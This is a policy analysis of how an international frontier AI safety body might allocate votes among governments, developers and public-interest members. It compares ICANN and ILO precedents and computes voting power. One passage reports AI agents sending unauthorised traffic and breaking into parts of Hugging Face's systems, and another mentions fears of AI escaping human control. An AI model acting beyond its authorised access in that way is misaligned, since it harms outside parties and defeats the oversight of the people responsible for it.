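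Google has come closest to asking for a vote. Its June paper proposed a board that combined independent directors with industry representatives, but did not specify the number of seats or the majority needed to adopt a rule. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most of the board to be independent, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. On such a board, companies could vote on rules but could not adopt one without outside support. They could still be able to block rules if adoption required a supermajority.

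On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council the next day. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would slow down and asked for both national and international standards. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* reports that the developers wanted the Council to establish international safety standards because AI systems might escape human control, help people make biological weapons or concentrate power in too few hands.

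None of these requests included a formal vote for companies in an international body, and no frontier developer appears to have publicly requested one elsewhere. The companies asked governments to create common standards but did not specify who would approve them. This weakens the claim that developers would take part only if they had a vote, though it does not show that they would refuse one.

The US government is a larger obstacle to an international body than the companies are. ABC News reports that Trump said the United States "rejects" a new global structure. As a permanent member of the Security Council, the United States can veto any Security Council resolution to create one. OpenAI had already asked the US government to lead a push for international technical standards, particularly for AI systems that improve themselves. The administration might accept an American-led arrangement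 more easily than a UN agency, but other governments would have less say in it.

Google's June paper proposes agreements under which other governments would automatically accept models that an American body had verified. Thomas would require foreign developers to meet that body's standards in the United States but give them no votes or board seats. His reasons include security clearances and Congress's unwillingness to let a Chinese company vote on American rules. A French developer would then have to meet standards on which its American competitors had voted. If France also accepted the body's verification at home, those competitors would have helped decide which models could enter the French market, and the French government would have had no vote.

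## Voting rules for an international frontier AI safety body, compared in numbers

The American body that Thomas proposed would give France no vote on rules that French developers must follow. An international body could give governments votes, but it would still have to decide whether developers also vote and how much their votes count. Most experience with such votes comes from the governance of labour and domain names, which both differ from frontier AI.

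### How frontier AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, mostly in the United States and China, so each leading one could have a vote. Having so few developers weakens the case for giving them votes, because a few firms can coordinate easily and may have powerful governments behind them. But it also means the body would lose more if any one of them stayed out. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argued in *The AI power paradox* that rules made without the companies are "doomed to fail". They wanted companies to sign AI agreements without having the same rights as states, even though Suleyman ran the AI developer Inflection at the time.

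No group opposes the developers in the way that trade unions oppose employers. Unions have dues-paying members who can strike, while a digital-rights charity has nothing a developer needs. This is probably the biggest weakness in the case for developers' votes, since employers at the ILO have always faced a workers' group with as many votes as their own.

The harm also falls largely on outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Employers and unions bargain over a workplace they share, but if developers and governments agreed on a shorter test, companies like Hugging Face would carry much of the risk. That weakens the case for developers' votes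 unless the likely victims vote too.

AI safety rules go out of date within months. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that models outgrow benchmarks and that a certificate issued at one point in time is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. Developers' engineers are often the first to notice that a test has stopped working, which is a reason to involve them in drafting. But the need for frequent updates is a reason not to let developers block them. When registrars block a new ICANN policy, their old duties remain about as useful as before, whereas an AI safety standard gets weaker when developers block an update to an obsolete test, even though its text stays the same.

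The best argument for giving developers votes is that the body could get access to their models in exchange. Developers hold most of the facts about their models, and Nguyen and colleagues report that outside evaluators get access only at a company's discretion, one release at a time. The body could let a developer vote only while evaluators can examine its models, including unreleased ones. But governments could get the same access without giving up any votes, by making it a condition of selling the model.

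### The debate over ICANN and the ILO as models

*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful example of principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom identified in communities that manage shared resources well. ICANN's members have defined roles, the people affected help make the rules, and sanctions increase in steps. These features did not prevent a policy on privacy services from stalling for ten years.

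*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) objects that ICANN deals with an "exceptionally narrow and easily defined category of disputes". Only one customer can hold a given domain name, and anyone can check who holds it. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgement, and competent testers may disagree.

ICANN also controls the internet's central directory, where every registry needs a place. Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, calls ICANN the only multistakeholder body with hard power in practice, because a registry that defies it can lose that place. AI has no such directory. In a comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, Mark Datysgeld notes that people can copy an open model, retrain it and run it wherever they like.

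Bayer would enforce the rules by registering the interfaces through which other software uses the most capable models. Developers that broke the rules could lose their registration. She acknowledges that unregistered interfaces and private systems could escape the scheme. This gap is serious because some capable models are free to download.

Bayer still wants companies to have a formal role, with governments keeping a veto over basic standards. She argues that this would bring companies' lobbying into the open, and that firms often agree on standards faster than rival governments do. The lobbying argument is doubtful, because a company with a seat can still lobby in private. Firms may well agree faster, but that helps the public only if the standard is good.

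Charles Mok, who serves on ICANN's nominating committee, doubts that anyone could repeat ICANN's history. In *Does the Multistakeholder Model Work?* (2026), he recalls that the US government was willing to hand over control when today's technology giants were small or did not yet exist. Governments now treat AI as a matter of economic and national security. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he adds that domain fees pay for wide participation at ICANN, while AI governance is starting from "heavy corporate capture".

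In a reply to Mok, Sophia Bekele attacked ICANN's appeals and accused him of holding ICANN up as a model. He answered that he had argued the opposite. They disagree about how well ICANN has treated civil society, but both reject ICANN as a template for AI.

Esther Dyson, ICANN's founding chair, considers it useful infrastructure but "pretty laissez-faire" as a regulator, and she does not want companies that profit from AI agents to set the rules for those agents (*Know your .agent!*, 2026). She has a stake in the argument because she advises a foundation that hopes to run a .agent domain ending with stricter rules, though she says her stake is not financial.

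The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains most of the internet's protocols, avoids formal votes. In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) quote its motto, which rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of rough consensus and working software. Its protocols beat a rival set that national delegations had negotiated at length. Mueller and Yoo likewise favour open consensus standards for AI, though they call them a "second-best" approach.

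Consensus of this kind suits rules that everyone gains by sharing. Two network operators that adopt the same protocol can exchange data, so each wants the other to adopt it. But a developer that adopts an expensive safety test may gain nothing and fall behind a rival that does not. Bucknall and colleagues also find that a few people and companies control the new protocols for AI agents, so avoiding formal votes doesn't guarantee that power is widely spread.

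The ILO's work on AI concerns jobs. In April 2026, representatives of governments, employers and workers adopted the ILO's first joint conclusions on AI in manufacturing. The digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2026) reports that during the talks on platform work, one group argued that regulating technology lay outside the ILO's mandate, and that the United States and some other governments agreed. That argument failed, but it would be much stronger against a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because such a test has little to do with employment.

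A new body could still copy the ILO's structure. *The Last Vote* (2025) goes further and proposes that groups with a stake in high-risk AI, including industry, make binding decisions together and hold vetoes. The voting rule would determine how much power that gives developers.

### Three voting rules for the same 40 members

Suppose an AI safety body has 40 members: 20 governments, 10 developers and 10 public-interest members. Each has one vote, and nobody abstains.

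Under a two-thirds rule, a standard needs 27 of the 40 votes, so 14 members can block it. The ten developers can therefore block a standard with the help of four governments or four public-interest members.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954, measures how often a voter is decisive. In the calculation, voters join the yes side one at a time, in random order. The decisive voter is the one who brings the total up to the threshold. A voter's power is the share of all orders in which that voter is decisive.

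If each of the three groups votes as a bloc, there are six possible orders.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Decisive group |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, developers, public interest | 20, **30**, 40 | Developers |
| Governments, public interest, developers | 20, **30**, 40 | Public interest |
| Developers, governments, public interest | 10, **30**, 40 | Governments |
| Public interest, governments, developers | 10, **30**, 40 | Governments |
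| Developers, public interest, governments | 10, 20, **40** | Governments |
| Public interest, developers, governments | 10, 20, **40** | Governments |

Governments are decisive in four of the six orders, so they have two-thirds of the power. Developers and public-interest members have a sixth each. Developers' share of the power is smaller than their quarter of the votes because governments can always win a vote with the public-interest members instead.

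A standard could instead require a majority within every group, meaning 11 governments, six developers and six public-interest members. *The Last Vote* proposes roughly this rule for high-risk AI. If the groups vote as blocs, the last group to agree is always decisive. Each group comes last in two of the six possible orders of agreement, so each has a third of the power. Under this rule, five of the ten developers can block a standard that the other 35 members support.

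If only governments adopt standards, as regulators do with the international drug guidelines, governments are decisive in every order and developers have no voting power. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests a similar rule for that network of government testing bodies. Countries with established institutes would vote, and companies would observe, to limit the risk of industry capture.

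| Rule | What developers need to block a standard | Governments' power | Developers' power | Public-interest members' power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | All ten developers and four allies | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Majority of every group | Five of the ten developers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Governments only | Enough governments to vote it down | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These shares measure only voting power. Developers would also have scored zero on the index for the EU's code of practice, where they had no vote but still got part of what they wanted.

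The shares also depend on who votes together. Governments rarely agree as a group, so it may be more realistic to assume that the ten developers vote together and the other 30 members vote individually. The developers can then join after any number of the others, from none to all 30, which gives 31 equally likely positions. They are decisive in the ten positions where 17 to 26 members have joined before them, because their ten votes then bring the total to 27 or more. Their power is therefore 10/31, or about 32 per cent. This is nearly double their earlier sixth, because the other members no longer vote as blocs. The developers gain less from voting together, since they would have 25 per cent between them if all 40 members voted individually.

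### When home governments side with the developers

Developers' first allies will often be their home governments. If the American and Chinese governments both vote with the developers, the group has 12 votes, two short of what it needs to block a standard under the two-thirds rule. If France and Canada, home to Mistral and Cohere, also join, it has the 14 votes it needs.

The same method gives the whole camp's power when everyone else votes individually. A camp with *w* ≤ 14 votes can join at any of 41 − *w* positions and is decisive in *w* of them, so its power is *w*/(41 − *w*).

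| Home governments in the camp | Camp's votes | Further allies needed to block | Camp's power if all others vote individually | Camp's power if the other governments and the public-interest members form blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 32% | 1/6 |
| Two | 12 | 2 | 41% | 1/6 |
| Four | 14 | 0 | 52% | 1/2 |

The last column does not change when the first two governments join, because the other 18 governments and the public-interest members still have 28 votes. When four home governments are in the camp, the remaining governments and the public-interest members have only 26 of the 27 votes they need. Every standard then needs the support of both the developers' camp and the other governments, so each of these two groups has half the power. The public-interest members keep their ten votes but have no power, because their support can never change the result.

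The two home governments matter more than one would expect from the unchanged figure. Suppose each government has a one in ten chance of opposing a standard for its own reasons, independently of the others, and all the public-interest members support it. Developers then get the four allies they need to block it about 13 per cent of the time. If the American and Chinese governments are already on their side, developers need only two of the other 18 and can block the standard about 55 per cent of the time.

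Governments can block a rule together for different reasons, as China and the United States did when both abstained on the fishing treaty in 2005. They could do the same with an AI safety rule, even though China might not want to help OpenAI or the United States to help DeepSeek.

When every group must approve a standard, developers already have a veto and gain nothing from their home governments' votes. The danger is that a government gains a veto through its developers. If five of the ten developers are American and the US government can tell them how to vote, it can veto every standard, even though it holds only one of the 20 government votes.

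If only governments vote, four home governments need three more to defeat a standard that requires two-thirds of the 20, or six more if it requires a simple majority. Removing the developers' votes therefore makes a standard harder to block, but developers could still block one through their home governments.

Large states may not accept one vote in 40. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers votes on rules built into AI chips, predicts that major states will demand enough votes to block a rule alone. It adds that very large companies might have the leverage to negotiate a vote for themselves. Blocking takes 14 votes in the 40-member body, so the United States and China would need 28 between them for each to block a rule alone. The charter could instead give each a veto. An American developer could then block a rule by persuading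 only its own government, and the other safeguards against blocking would have little effect.

### Which safeguards would work

A body could let developers vote only on technical annexes and leave the main standards to governments. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would similarly give states a veto over basic standards but not over technical enforcement. Under that proposal, companies could not define the categories of risk alone.

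But annexes often contain the most important decisions, such as whether outside testing lasts three days or eight weeks. Developers' votes would be safer on subjects where the firms know a lot and gain little from a weak rule, such as the format of incident reports or secure ways to give testers access.

Annexes also have to change quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let a technical body change some rules immediately, but the changes would lapse after a time unless a council of governments approved them. An AI safety body could update its tests the same way, so that opponents of a change would no longer benefit from delay. But the draft also gives every council member a veto, which would let one home government undo a new test.

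Recusal, meaning that a member with a direct interest does not vote, works for individual cases. If the body is deciding whether a developer broke a testing rule, that developer can step aside and the other 39 members can decide with 26 votes. Recusal works badly for general standards, which affect all ten developers. If they all step aside and the threshold falls to two-thirds of the remaining 30 members, 20 votes are enough, and governments can adopt a standard over the objections of every public-interest member. If the threshold stays at 27, the developers' ten missing votes have the same effect as ten votes against. A body that wants developers to step aside from every general standard has little reason to give them votes on standards.

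Published votes would make it possible to hold a company to account, which ICANN's secret ballot on the abuse rules did not. But the reasons matter more than the tally, because most of the bargaining happens before the vote. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that before acting on a major decision, AI companies record who supplied the evidence for it, who challenged it and who made it. They would withhold challengers' names from the public so that junior staff can object safely. A standards body could keep the same kind of record for every amendment, and would need to give similar protection to engineers who disagree with their employer's vote. The drawback of publishing votes is that a government can more easily check whether its companies voted as instructed.

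A fallback rule deals with blocking more directly. Suppose members have 90 days to find 27 votes, after which two-thirds of the governments, 14 of the 20, can adopt a standard alone. Developers would then need seven governments on their side to block a standard, up from four. But governments that dislike compromise could wait for the deadline. The body could discourage this by making any fallback standard expire after a year and by requiring governments to publish and answer the other members' last proposal. It would also need staff who can write a usable test without the developers' help.

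Seats for smaller and open-model developers would help if their interests differ from those of the leading firms. If the leading firms have six of the ten developer seats, the others have four, and each side votes as a bloc, then governments and the leading firms together have 26 votes. That is one too few to adopt a rule that shuts out open models, so they would also need the smaller developers or the public-interest members. Across the 24 possible orders of the four blocs, the public-interest members' power rises from a sixth to a quarter, the governments' falls from two-thirds to seven-twelfths, and the two groups of developers have a twelfth each. The extra seats don't help when large and small developers all want a weaker test.

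Public-interest members need funding because their absence can hurt a standard's chances as much as a vote against it. If five of the ten cannot afford to attend and the threshold is two-thirds of votes cast, a standard needs 24 of 35 votes, and 12 can block it. Developers then need two governments to join them in blocking it, instead of four. If the threshold stays at 27 votes, nine votes against are enough, so the developers can block the standard alone. Paying for travel and technical staff is probably the cheapest protection. Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money out of defining what counts as safe, and the same rule could apply to the grants that help public-interest members take part.

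Developers' voting rights could also expire. If removing these rights takes a charter amendment with 27 votes, the developers and four governments can block their removal indefinitely. If the rights lapse after five years unless 27 members vote to renew them, the developers need support from 17 of the other 30 members. If developers can't vote on the renewal, they need two-thirds of those 30, or 20 members.

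A developer that expects its vote to expire has less reason to make concessions now in return for goodwill later, and it may stop sharing information as the expiry date approaches. Renewing each developer's vote separately, based on whether it gave testers the access it had promised, would reduce this problem.

### Who would fill the public-interest seats

The ten public-interest votes check the developers only if the people who hold them are independent. If four of those people regularly side with the developers, the developers have the 14 votes needed to block any standard without a government's vote. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the interests of a board's public members gradually change. One example would be a researcher on the board who hopes to join a developer next year.

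Finding people who can speak for the public is also hard. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that participants in such bodies usually select themselves, so they have a weak claim to democratic legitimacy. Dyson recalls that ICANN's committee for ordinary users struggled to interest them, because domain names matter little in most people's lives. AI matters more to many people, but few will follow a dispute over the length of a test.

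Established organisations have the staff to follow standard-setting. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public-interest organisations. They suggest RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group, as possible partners in testing models. Even groups that favour stronger rules need their funding checked. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls for governments and civil society to join the companies in setting standards. The think tank discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors and says that they do not influence its findings.

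The developers' own staff may be closest to the unions' position. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that AI workers have the knowledge and some of the power to change how companies behave. Some have criticised their employers in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as a reckless race, while Evan Hubinger stayed and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Workers can also refuse to work, which gives them leverage that a charity lacks. But many own shares in their company and may care more about its survival than about strangers whose systems its models could damage.

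Having several groups choose the ten members would be safer than relying on one. For example, unions and consumer organisations could choose four, universities three, and hospitals, power companies and others exposed to cyberattacks the remaining three. Each member would disclose all income from developers and wait two years before working for one. Developers could get the four votes they need from a single group only if all four members chosen by unions and consumer organisations sided with them.

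### How China's developers would be represented

A body could give a seat to every developer above a computing threshold, whatever its nationality. If six American developers, three Chinese and one French qualified, the American side, including its government, would have seven of the 40 votes (17.5 per cent) and the Chinese side four. Bayer sees this extra weight for leading AI powers as an advantage because it reflects their importance while governments remain equal. The other 18 governments might regard the six American developers' votes as extra votes for the US government.

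If every group had to approve a standard, the six American developers could win the developers' vote by themselves, while the three Chinese developers would need two more votes to block one. China would then have little reason to join. Limiting each country's developers to four of the ten seats would stop either country's developers from controlling the group, though the leading American firms would object that they build more of the models.

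A Chinese developer might also vote as its government wants rather than by its own judgment. Bremmer and Suleyman wrote that China has integrated its technology companies into the state, and Mok thinks its policies are meant to capture them. American developers have more freedom to oppose their government, as Anthropic has done in court, but it can put heavy pressure on them too. If a company votes as its government tells it to, its seat adds only expertise that the government could have brought in its own delegation.

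Adan and colleagues would admit individual Chinese researchers, university centres and safety organisations as associates or observers. Existing members might accept this more easily than full membership for the Chinese government, and it would bring in useful knowledge, but it would not commit Alibaba or DeepSeek to anything. Axios reports that Hassabis wants the rules of his American-led body to cover frontier models from every country. Chinese developers would then be subject to rules that neither they nor their government had voted on.

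*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible memberships: the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul declaration on AI safety, a group built around the United States and China, and a body open to all. China is promoting its own open body. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts that body's approach, which stresses sovereignty and development, with Western groups that accept a smaller membership so that their members share democratic values.

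If the United States and China had rival bodies, each could write standards for its own side's developers, and a developer could then look for the easier test. If both governments instead joined one body as voting members, and their companies could only draft standards and give evidence, they would avoid arguing over how many seats each country's developers should get. Both would still have to accept that other governments could outvote them on a test their own companies would have to pass.
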